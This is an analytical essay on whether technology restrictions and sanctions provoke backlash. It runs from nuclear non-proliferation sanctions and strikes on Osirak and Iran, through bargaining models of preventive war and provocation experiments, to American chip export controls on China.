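Sanctions worked on one of the seven states that suffered them (14%), but the policy as a whole stopped 15 of 21 (71%). This applies Drezner's selection argument about economic sanctions to nuclear weapons.

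By the same logic, sanctions should work after they begin if the target has misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan, which both stopped their programmes, had started them before the laws of the 1970s and did not expect punishment. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the symposium, adds that Iraq, and Iran for a time, backed down because the sanctions cost more than they had expected. Both faced penalties from many countries at once.

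The effect of the American threat is hard to separate statistically from everything else that changed at about the same time. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that the main exporters of nuclear equipment began coordinating their own restrictions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of disarmament, had come into force in 1970. Miller's result holds when he controls for whether a state had ratified the treaty, but Fuhrmann suspects that comparing the years before and after 1976 may still capture some of the treaty's wider influence. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to stop the spread of the bomb and worked with the United States to do so.

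A further difficulty with Miller's measure of dependence is that some of what looks like fear of punishment may be the effect of American protection. A country with American troops on its soil has a lot to lose from a break with Washington, but it also has less need of a bomb, because the Americans are there to defend it. The pool of candidates may also have shrunk, since the states keenest on nuclear weapons had mostly started programmes by 1980. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but I would be surprised if they explained the whole pattern, because South Korea and Taiwan both faced serious threats and still gave up programmes they had started.

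The 19 failures show that determined states kept going under sanctions, but not whether the sanctions sped them up or slowed them down, so they can't be counted as 19 cases of backlash. In Pakistan, sanctions were barely tested, because Washington set its objections aside when it needed Pakistani help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

The threat of sanctions may be becoming less effective. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, though people in South Korea now openly discuss acquiring them. Anderson, Bell and Tretter argue in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) that American policy has helped keep proliferation slow since 1945 but is becoming less effective. Miller worries that Washington has repeatedly punished states that limited their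 programmes, even though a threat deters only if compliance brings relief (CNAS, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, 2019).

### Bombing nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. For years many people cited the raid as proof that a single strike could end a nuclear programme.

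The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged that view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She argued that Iraq's nuclear effort lacked direction before the raid. Some officials wanted the option of a weapon, but Saddam Hussein had not given the scientists a clear order or the organisation to build one, and the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose. The attack led him to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Without the reactor, the scientists had to enrich uranium, which was harder. They wasted a great deal of effort, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

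The best-known figures for the change come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected. He told CNN in 2003 that the programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians and a $400 million investment before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. Hamza gave no date for the later figures, and former colleagues have disputed much else that he said, so the figures are only a rough guide.

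If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no real weapons programme in 1981, Osirak is the clearest backlash among the cases here. Israel attacked the reactor to keep Iraq from getting a bomb, and the attack gave Iraq a reason to try in earnest. Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam's ambitions were clear enough, and that with a working reactor Iraq might have found a quicker route to a bomb by 1990. The programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which led to the 1991 Gulf War and then intrusive inspections. If Iraq had not invaded, the backlash might have been much worse.

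Attacks also happen in unusual circumstances. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) that, between 1941 and 2000, a state was more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking another's nuclear facilities when the two had recently fought, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. Such governments might well rebuild in secret whether or not a strike made them angrier, so counting how many rebuilt would exaggerate the effect of the bombing. Not every target rebuilds, either. Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, and no replacement came to light before civil war broke out there four years later.

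Iran is the largest test so far. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Uranium at that level has already been through most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. By the agency's usual measure, the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

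An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Inspectors could not settle the question because Iran suspended cooperation with the agency at the start of July. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but at the end of 2025 they still had no access to the three that the Americans had bombed and could not confirm where the uranium enriched to 60% was. In November, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere because its plants had been attacked, but that it would not give up its right to do so. Iranian officials continued to deny wanting a bomb.

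The strikes therefore delayed Iran's program somewhat but left outsiders knowing much less about what Iran was doing. They also did not bring a settlement, and the United States and Iran were at war in 2026. That war makes the long-term effect of the 2025 strikes very hard to isolate, because whatever Iran builds or gives up from now on will be a response to both. Iraq's actions after the Osirak strike took most of a decade to become clear, and it is too early to judge whether the strikes on Iran succeeded or provoked a backlash.

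### Supercomputers for India and China

In the 1980s India tried to buy an American Cray supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science. The US government feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and agreed to sell only a less powerful model for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, or C-DAC, to build a supercomputer in India.

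C-DAC's engineers could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so they linked many slower ones. The PARAM 8000, which they unveiled in 1991, used processors from the British firm Inmos. The version with 256 of them had a peak speed of about one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second. The two-processor Cray that India had wanted peaked at a little under half that. Peak speeds overstate the PARAM's performance relative to the Cray's, because it is much harder to keep 256 small processors busy than two large ones. Still, the PARAM was good enough for C-DAC to sell copies abroad.

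Indians often say that American denial created an Indian supercomputer industry, and in a sense it did. But C-DAC's PARAM 10000 of 1998 had a peak of about 100 gigaflops, when the fastest American machine had already passed 1,000. The refusal delayed India by perhaps three or four years and led to a substitute that relied on foreign chips. This is difficult to call backlash, because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, long before the refusal, and nobody has shown that PARAM helped India build its later weapons sooner.

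China was in a stronger position. In 2013 its Tianhe-2, which ran on American Intel processors, became the world's fastest computer. It reached 33.9 petaflops (million billion calculations a second) on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. Its owners planned to roughly double its peak speed with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its list of restricted buyers, saying it believed Tianhe machines had supported work on nuclear explosives. Intel did not get a licence to supply the upgrade.

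Sixteen months later, in June 2016, China presented Sunway TaihuLight, which reached 93 petaflops with processors designed in China. It was 2.7 times as fast as Tianhe-2 and remained the world's fastest for two years. Many commentators concluded that the ban had backfired.

The ban is unlikely to explain TaihuLight, which was already in development when the ban began. Designing a processor and building a machine of that size takes years, and an earlier generation of the same Chinese processor family was already running a large supercomputer in 2011. The ban had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2, whose owners replaced the Intel accelerators with Chinese ones. The upgraded machine reached 61.4 petaflops and entered the world rankings in 2018, two or three years later than planned.

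TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggested. Linpack mainly measures arithmetic speed, but many scientific programs spend most of their time moving data, and TaihuLight had slow memory. On HPCG, a test meant to reflect such programs, it reached about 0.37 petaflops in 2016, against 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2.

The ban thus delayed one machine and gave Chinese processors a guaranteed customer, while China's overall lead in the rankings grew through work already under way. If the United States aimed to deny China computing power for nuclear weapons research, the ban failed. A critic who calls the result a backlash would have to show that the extra support for domestic processors eventually outweighed the delay. Outsiders are now badly placed to judge this because, after further American restrictions, Chinese centres largely stopped entering their newest machines in the public rankings.

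### Encryption, satellites and navigation

The United States classed strong encryption as a munition during the Cold War and still required a licence to export it in the 1990s, because it wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications. Software companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one such key in eight days using idle time on computers he had access to.

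According to Woodward and Rogoyski, knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software, American companies lobbied against the controls to avoid losing sales, and the government dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. By then foreign firms were meeting the demand that American companies had been restricted from supplying. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999.

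The controls probably slowed the arrival of strong encryption in ordinary products, which helped the intelligence agencies somewhat. But the controls could not keep it from a foreign government or a careful criminal. They also did lasting damage at home, because many websites kept supporting the weak export keys for compatibility. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make modern browsers and servers use these keys, and American government sites were among those exposed. The policy produced a short delay followed by complete substitution, and the US government eventually decided it was not worth keeping.

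Export controls on satellites hurt the American satellite industry. In 1999, the United States began to treat commercial communications satellites as munitions, after Congress accused American companies of improving China's missiles by helping to investigate failed Chinese rocket launches. The rule applied to satellites and parts sold to any country, including allies. European manufacturers advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched some of them.

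Most estimates have the American share of satellite manufacturing falling from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% within several years, though the figures vary with what is counted. A slump in telecommunications after 2000 also hurt sales, so the rule does not account for the whole decline. Congress changed course at the end of 2012, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back under ordinary export rules, though not for China. This case is closer to backlash than the encryption case, because the restriction pushed allied customers and suppliers away from American industry, on which the armed forces also relied, while China continued to improve its rockets. No one knows how much faster China would have improved them with American help.

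Other countries also built replacements for American satellite navigation, although the United States restricted access to it even less. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000. Europe built Galileo, and Woodward and Rogoyski also point to Russia's revival of GLONASS and China's construction of BeiDou. They put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. Russia and China would probably have wanted their own military navigation systems anyway, so Galileo is better evidence that the mere possibility of denial leads to substitution.

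## Models and experiments on when pressure causes conflict, 1995 to 2022

Bargaining models of war offer one possible explanation for why Japan responded to an embargo by fighting, while the Soviet Union, India and China mostly responded to restrictions by copying, buying and building technology. In these models, if a restriction shifts the future balance of strength far enough and fast enough, the side losing ground does better by fighting at once. The models assume leaders decide by calm calculation. Later experiments tested whether pressure can make people more willing to fight even when it also means they would lose more by fighting.

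### How a shift in power can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that agree on who would probably win should therefore both prefer a settlement that divides the prize according to their chances and shares what the war would have destroyed. One reason they may fail to settle is the commitment problem that Fearon illustrated with his gunslingers. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gave a general condition for when this problem leads to war. A two-period version keeps the main idea.

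The restricting state and the target are dividing a prize worth 1 today and W in the future. If they fight today, the winner takes all of it in both periods. The restricting state would win a war today with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2. A war reduces the two sides' combined payoff by c, whenever they fight it. Both sides know all these numbers.

Suppose a restriction will make the restricting state stronger, so that p2 is higher than p1. The target's best time to fight is now, when war would give it an expected (1 − p1)(1 + W), minus its own cost of fighting. To prevent that war, the restricting state must offer at least as much. It can give up all of today's prize, which is worth 1, and promise a share of the future prize, W. But once it is stronger, it could get p2 × W by fighting, minus its own cost, so the target will not believe a promise that would leave the restricting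 state with less. The most the target can expect from peace is therefore 1 + (1 − p2)W, plus the restricting state's cost of fighting.

Leaving the costs aside, war today is better for the target than peace by W(p2 − p1) − p1. The two sides' costs add up to c, so the target fights now if

W(p2 − p1) − p1 > c

The term W(p2 − p1) is what the target would lose in the future as the balance moves against it. The restricting state can make up part of that loss by handing over all of today's prize, which gives the target p1 more than it would expect to win by fighting today. If the remaining loss is greater than c, no believable offer is good enough.

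If the target is the one growing stronger, the same steps apply with the roles reversed. The restricting state then fights now if

W(p1 − p2) − (1 − p1) > c

Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the two sides could share by avoiding it. In this version the surplus is c.

Both formulas make the assumption most favorable to peace, that the side growing stronger concedes everything it credibly can. In Fearon's model, the rising state instead makes every demand, and once it is strong it demands so much that the other side barely prefers giving in to fighting. The declining side therefore gets none of the savings from peace. Under that assumption, the two-period version produces war whenever the left-hand side of either formula is above zero. Real bargaining probably falls somewhere between these two assumptions.

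In both versions, the declining side fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it has no reason to fear an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States wanted to stop Iraq from gaining the bargaining power that control of so much oil would bring, although it did not expect Iraq to invade American territory.

### Too little restriction and too much

In an invented case, W is 4, p1 is 0.4 and c is 0.3, and each side bears half the cost. The target is catching up quickly, so without a restriction the restricting state's chance of winning a later war falls to 0.1. A moderate restriction slows the target enough to keep that chance at 0.3, and a harsh one weakens the target enough to raise it to 0.7.

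| Restriction | p2 | Side losing ground | Its payoff from war now | Most it can expect from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Restricting state | 1.85 | 1.55 | Restricting state attacks |
| Moderate | 0.3 | Restricting state | 1.85 | 2.35 | Peace |
| Harsh | 0.7 | Target | 2.85 | 2.35 | Target attacks |

The formulas give the same answers. With no restriction, the restricting state attacks because 4 × 0.3 − 0.6, or 0.6, exceeds the cost of 0.3. Under the moderate restriction, the value falls to 4 × 0.1 − 0.6, or −0.2, so it stays at peace. Under the harsh restriction, the target's value is 4 × 0.3 − 0.4, or 0.8, so the target attacks. With these numbers, there is peace if p2 ends up between 0.175 and 0.575. Under Fearon's assumption about who makes the demands, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.5.

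The moderate restriction does not harm the target in this example. The target gets at least 2.85 in peace, which is what the immediate war it would otherwise face is worth to it. The restriction keeps the target from becoming too strong, which the target could not convincingly promise on its own. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some of its new strength to make such a promise convincing. But a target that never believed it was about to be attacked would see only that a foreign government had cut its future chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7.

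A restricting state that knew all these numbers would have no reason to choose the harsh restriction, because stopping at a p2 of 0.5 would avoid the war and leave it at least as well off. So if a restriction provokes war in this model, somebody may have misjudged its severity or lost control of it, as Roosevelt did when his officials turned a partial limit on oil into a complete stop. The other possibility is that the target doesn't trust the restricting state to stop at a moderate level. If the target expects p2 to reach 0.7 eventually, it has a reason to fight while the restriction is still mild. The restricting state could promise not to go further, but *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) found that people believe such promises less when they come from a more powerful state.

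The risk of war depends heavily on the size of the future prize, W. If W were 1 instead of 4, no shift in power could cause a war in the example, because handing over today's prize would always be enough compensation. If W were 20, peace would hold only if p2 stayed between 0.355 and 0.435. Restricting a technology, or leaving it unrestricted, is therefore much more dangerous when both sides expect it to decide the next fifty years than when it matters mainly today.

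This result depends partly on the assumption that the cost of war stays fixed while the prize grows. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction d of the prize. For very patient states, a shift in power of size Δ then leads to preventive war if Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, preventive war requires one side's chance of winning to change by more than 0.25. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. In this model, two states that could ruin each other with nuclear weapons have no good reason to fight an all-out war over a restriction, though the model is of little use for understanding smaller clashes.

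Whether a shift in power leads to war also depends on how abrupt it is. States often bargain over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as a mountain pass. A supply of advanced chips could be another example. Each concession makes the other side stronger and able to ask for more. Fearon showed that the two sides never fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, but that they do fight if one would change it abruptly. He suggests that this helps explain why Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad. The Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and their refusal led to war.

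On this reasoning, tightening a restriction in small steps is less likely to lead to war than a sudden cutoff with the same eventual effect, because the two sides can adjust their terms as they go. But a slow restriction also gives the target more time to stockpile, smuggle and build substitutes, so a government more worried about evasion than war would want to tighten faster.

### Sanctions that keep the peace

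McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that a state facing an unwelcome shift in power can use sanctions to smooth the shift and so avoid a preventive war it might otherwise start. The moderate restriction in the example works the same way. Their argument is probably the strongest theoretical one that restriction can keep the peace, because it doesn't require the target to give in or to like the restricting state any better.

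Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* describes a model in which sanctions reduce consumption in both countries but shift military power towards the country that imposes them. That country chooses whether to impose sanctions, and the two can then accept terms or fight. Weak sanctions do little to change the shift in power, so they don't remove the reason for war. Very severe sanctions can push the target to arm faster, or to attack before they take effect. Moderate sanctions reduce the risk of war most. The most effective level depends on how much the two economies rely on each other, since a target that imports little can't lose much.

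McCormack and Pascoe point out that sanctions meant to preserve a state's position can look like failures. In a hypothetical case, the restricting state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.4 to 0.3 with a moderate restriction, but would have fallen to 0.1 without it.

They apply the argument to two cases in which a state used sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. In one, the United States restricted trade with Iran during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s. Iran's defence budget and armed forces had grown dramatically in the years before, but its forces depended on Western weapons and spare parts and had to use poor replacements. By the end of the war, only 12 of its original 500 helicopters were working, according to Peace Science Digest. Iran had received only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war and less than a quarter of the aircraft it had planned to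 buy.

These figures are good evidence that cutting off spare parts can cripple an army that relies on foreign equipment, but weaker evidence that the sanctions prevented a war. Iran also lost equipment in eight years of fighting, and it had itself cancelled many of the Shah's foreign arms orders during the 1979 revolution. The war the sanctions would have to have prevented is a US attack on a stronger Iran, and it is unclear whether the United States would have launched one. The case also provides little evidence about targets that make most of their own weapons.

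Restrictions can also reduce what countries would lose in a war, an effect the invented case left out by holding c fixed. Two countries that trade heavily would both lose that trade if they fought, but they have less to lose if a restriction has already ended it. In the invented case, lowering c from 0.3 to 0.1 shrinks the peaceful range for p2 from 0.175–0.575 to 0.225–0.525.

In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) combined a model of trade with one of diplomacy and war to estimate how reduced trade affected the risk of conflict between Russia and Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine cut much of its trade with Russia. They estimate that this reduced the economic damage Ukraine would suffer in a war but made conflict more likely. The estimate depends on the model and can't be checked against what would have happened had the trade continued, but the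 mechanism is plausible.

A threat to impose sanctions if a war begins can discourage war, because the target suffers only if it fights. In Kustra's (2022) terms, the threat deters if the sanctions would harm the target more than the policy they punish benefits it. A government that has already cut off most of its trade with a rival has given up much of this threat. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether to restrict trade, if some want to weaken the rival and others want to deter it from attacking.

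Powell describes another way peace can become too expensive. A state that must spend heavily every year to deter a rival may decide that trying to eliminate the rival would cost less. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A restriction that keeps the rival's forces small could reduce this yearly spending, but the savings would have to exceed the lost trade and the expense of enforcement.

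### Why sanctions and fighting occur together

Restrictions are often part of a longer dispute, and both sides know it. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) built a model in which each government considers future disputes as well as the present one. Suppose the target would lose 5 by giving in to a demand and 8 under sanctions. A target that expects to get on well with the other state gives in. A target that expects many more disputes also considers how much giving in now would weaken its position in them. If that adds 4 to the loss from giving in, it refuses, since 9 is more than 8.

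Expecting conflict makes a state considering sanctions more willing to impose them, even when they are expensive for it. So governments are most willing to use economic pressure against the rivals who will concede least, and have little wish to pressure friendly states, which would concede more. Drezner tested these predictions statistically and reported strong support for them.

Rivals tend both to sanction and to fight each other, so a link between the two proves little about cause. In his doctoral dissertation, *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, Venteicher (2009) looked for a link between sanctions and militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. He found that violence between two states became more likely in the year after one sanctioned the other. The pattern was strong after 1990, but his theory fitted the data poorly in the 1970s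 and 1980s, when governments used sanctions less.

Venteicher explains this finding as escalation by the sender. In his account, a government that wants something starts with the easiest tool, a threat of sanctions. If the target refuses and the issue matters enough to the government, it imposes the sanctions, and if those fail it may use force. The sanctions are a sign of how much the sender cares about the issue. Critics of restrictions might cite the finding as evidence of backlash, but it is only compatible with targets lashing out and doesn't show that they do.

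He also tested the common belief that sanctions on one country deter others. He looked for changes in American relations with countries in the same region as a sanctioned state, and with countries known for similar human rights abuses. He found no direct evidence that these countries responded, though he thought this might be due to poor measurement.

An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison of sanctioned and unsanctioned pairs of states could be. In it, 100 of 1,000 pairs have a serious quarrel. The chance of fighting in a given year is 10% for those pairs and 1% for the others. Governments impose sanctions in 60 of the 100 serious quarrels and in 45 of the other 900 pairs. If sanctions have no effect, about 6.1% of the sanctioned pairs will fight, against 1.4% of the unsanctioned ones. Someone who knew only these totals might conclude that sanctions made fighting more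 than four times as likely. Even if sanctions halved the risk of fighting, the sanctioned pairs would fight about twice as often as the rest.

Researchers try to deal with this by controlling for what makes some pairs more hostile than others, but it is hard to measure how much a government cares about an issue and what it expects its rival to do next. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call the selection problems in this field insurmountable. That may be too pessimistic, but researchers don't yet have a reliable statistical estimate of how much a restriction raises or lowers the risk of war.

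The formal theory also does not predict which crises will end in war. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, the formula can at most identify situations in which war is possible, and a single peaceful outcome after a harsh restriction would not refute it.

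### Pressure that makes people more determined

In the models so far, resistance always becomes less attractive as its downsides grow. Most research on public opinion and war similarly finds that American support for a military mission falls as casualties rise. Yet governments and publics sometimes seem to become more determined after an attack or a threat. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) investigated whether this happens and why.

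Their explanation is that pressure puts a target's reputation and honour at stake. If it backs down, others may expect it to back down again, and its own people may feel humiliated. Suppose a target values the thing in dispute at 6 but would lose 8 by fighting for it, so it gives way. A threat then raises the losses from fighting to 10, as the threatener intended, but also makes backing down humiliating, which the target counts as a loss of 5. Fighting now leaves the target at −4 and backing down leaves it at −5, so it fights.

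There are many apparent examples in history, including the rise in American support for war after Pearl Harbor, but each has other explanations. Americans might already have been willing to fight if Japan challenged them directly, and the attack was such a challenge. They might have learned from it that Japan was more dangerous than they had thought. Or they might have wanted to recover what they had already lost, as people sometimes keep putting money into a failing project.

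Dafoe and his co-authors designed their experiments to separate these explanations. They showed an online sample of US citizens different versions of a confrontation between American and Chinese military aircraft over the East China Sea and asked what the United States should do. In one version, a Chinese attack killed an American pilot. Of the respondents who read this version, 64% were willing to use military force to back American claims, compared with 40% in the control group. Those who read about the attack also accepted greater economic losses, more military casualties and a higher risk of war.

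Random assignment rules out existing hostility between states as an explanation, and asking people directly about their willingness to fight avoids inferring it from their behavior. But the attack also changed what respondents believed about China's military intentions and capabilities, so some of the 24-point difference could be a sensible response to new information.

To deal with this, the researchers described two aircraft that either nearly collided or did collide, killing the American pilot. Because chance seemed to decide the outcome, respondents in the two groups had similar beliefs about China's capabilities and intentions. Those who read about the death still preferred stronger escalation (p = 0.002, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand trials if the death had no effect). They also accepted higher economic costs, though the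 evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.044). The researchers report a clear effect on only these two of their four measures, so the collision result is better evidence that provocation exists than that its effect is as large as the attack result suggests.

In another version, the American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm during a routine patrol. This death did not make respondents more willing to fight on any of the four measures, as it should have if people simply wanted to make up for a loss. Respondents seem to have reacted to a loss only when it came from a confrontation with China.

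The researchers also asked respondents what had influenced their answers. Avoiding the risk of a deadly conflict mattered most overall. After the attack or the collision, however, respondents gave less weight to that risk and more to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. The evidence that they also cared more about America's reputation was weaker. The results therefore support honour and revenge as motives somewhat more than a calculated wish to deter future challenges, though these motives are hard to separate in practice.

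Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, ran two survey experiments in China and a quasi-experiment, which used a real event involving American naval patrols in the South China Sea in place of random assignment. When people saw incidents as provocations, they put more pressure on the Chinese government to respond and disapproved more if it did nothing, rather than simply rallying around their leaders.

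A leader who calls a foreign action a provocation can therefore put himself under pressure to respond. The Chinese study found this effect whether the provocation was hypothetical, remembered, exaggerated or real. So the pressure depends both on what the foreign state did and on whether the target's government chose to make an issue of it, which it may do for its own reasons.

None of these experiments tested a trade restriction. Many of the historical cases that Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang reviewed involved deaths, which refusing an export licence does not cause. But they found that threats could also provoke without doing immediate harm. In the 1790s, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the angry American public backed a stronger military. Judging from such cases, the researchers think an act provokes more when it is explicit, public, insulting or plainly intentional,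 and when nobody apologises for it. A quiet licensing decision would then be less provocative than the same decision announced in a speech about keeping the target weak. This reasoning is sensible, but it goes beyond what the experiments measured.

Some policymakers have chosen a restriction because they thought it less provocative than the alternative. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara favoured a naval blockade over an air strike partly because he thought a sudden military move might provoke a Soviet response that led to general war. *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (Cho 2018) cites this as an example of a long-standing concern about provocation. A blockade is much more forceful than an export control, but either can be the milder option once a government has decided to act.

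### From angry citizens to government decisions

A survey respondent decides in a few minutes and faces no consequences for a hawkish answer, while a government has weeks or months, its own intelligence reports, and ministers who will have to find the soldiers and the money. The government's anger may fade before it acts. Surveys also can't show whether the target is able to act on its anger. A state with no good military option may be furious and still limit itself to a protest or a new subsidy for its own factories.

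Leaders may not always be calmer than their citizens. Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and found that attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall and that elites and internet users were more hawkish still. If the same is true of the people who advise the government, surveys of ordinary citizens might understate the pressure for a tough response.

Cho tried to connect individuals' reactions to provocation with the behaviour of governments. He used a survey experiment to test whether provocation works through anger and concern for honour, then built three formal models of crises from the findings. He also used Chinese sources to study China's war with India in 1962 and its border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. Case studies can show leaders reacting to an insult, which a survey can't, but they can't hold other factors constant. Both of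 these conflicts were also territorial disputes in which soldiers were already facing each other.

Public anger can also affect a government that doesn't share it, if its leaders would lose their jobs by conceding. Powell modelled this with two domestic factions, one of them in power. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. Treated as a single actor, it should accept any offer of at least 0.45 of the prize, and its rival would offer up to 0.55. Now suppose the ruling faction gets 80% of whatever the state has, but only 20% if it loses power. It has a 90% chance of staying in power if it fights and wins, but only a 50% chance if it concedes. It will then hold out for about 0.67, more than the rival will give, so the two states go to war. If it had an 80% chance of staying in power after conceding, it would accept 0.49 and there would be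 no war.

The experiments suggest that provocation could lower a leader's chance of staying in power after a concession, but they don't measure by how much. Disapproval in a survey doesn't mean a leader will lose power, especially in a country without competitive elections. Chinese leaders also have ways to reduce disapproval. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe report two survey experiments in China in which citizens disapproved more of inaction after their government had explicitly threatened force. Yet citizens approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out, so a leader who avoids specific threats may be able to satisfy the public with words.

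Quek and Johnston reached a similar conclusion in *Can China Back Down?*, using a survey experiment they ran in China in 2015 about an imagined conflict with Japan. Leaders could make it easier to back down by appealing to China's peaceful identity, pointing to the harm conflict would do to the country's development, accepting United Nations mediation, or promising economic sanctions in place of force. If governments choose sanctions, public anger may lead to trade retaliation more often than to war.

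## Chip controls and China's replacement of foreign chips, 2018 to 2026

China has responded to American chip controls by building factories, smuggling chips and renting computers abroad. Since 2025 it has also turned away chips that the US government was willing to let it buy. Critics see this as the backlash they predicted. But if the aim was to delay China, the controls have backfired only if China gets powerful AI hardware sooner because of them.

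### From one company to a whole country

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, for seven years. ZTE had illegally shipped American technology to Iran and North Korea, then misled officials about punishing the staff responsible. Because it depended on American chips, ZTE halted most of its business within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board.

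Huawei, a much larger Chinese technology company, got no comparable offer. In May 2019 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for American sales to Huawei, citing alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran and a risk to national security. TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed, so in 2020 the department extended the rule to foreign factories that used American machines or software. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

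Huawei's phone business suffered badly. *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that phones with Huawei's own Kirin chips did not return to the market until August 2023, and that Huawei has since shipped over 100 million devices with them. The think tank CEPA treats the 2023 phone as proof that China can innovate despite sanctions, but the phone is also evidence of a three-year delay. TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 chip on a 5-nanometre process, while the Chinese foundry SMIC made the 2023 chip on an older, less dense 7-nanometre one.

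In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. A month later the controls covered all of China.

| Date | What the rule denied | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips above set limits on both arithmetic speed and connection speed; machines for making advanced chips; American engineers' help with advanced chipmaking | Hinder Chinese weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance |
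| October 2023 | AI chips above set limits on arithmetic, whatever their connection speed; sales to Chinese companies' affiliates abroad | Close gaps in the 2022 rule |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor; more chipmaking machines; supplies to 140 more companies | Slow China's production of advanced chips for weapons and AI |

The 2022 rule had a large gap because it restricted only chips that were fast at both calculating and communicating with other chips. Communication speed matters because developers train a big model on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned originals. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before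 the 2023 revision stopped the sales.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its best chip at the time but high memory bandwidth. That made it weak for training models but good for running them. ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for them too. So the controls did not seriously limit China's supply of new training chips until late 2023, or its supply of memory until the end of 2024.

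### How denial produces substitutes

Before the restrictions, a Chinese developer had little reason to buy a Chinese AI chip. Nvidia's chips were faster and came with CUDA, mature software that engineers already knew. Huawei's equivalent had too few users to expose its faults, and those faults kept more developers from using it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes how restrictions could reverse this. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's instead, which exposes bottlenecks, and Huawei uses what it learns to improve its software and its next chip. Epoch AI thinks that this process has barely started and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

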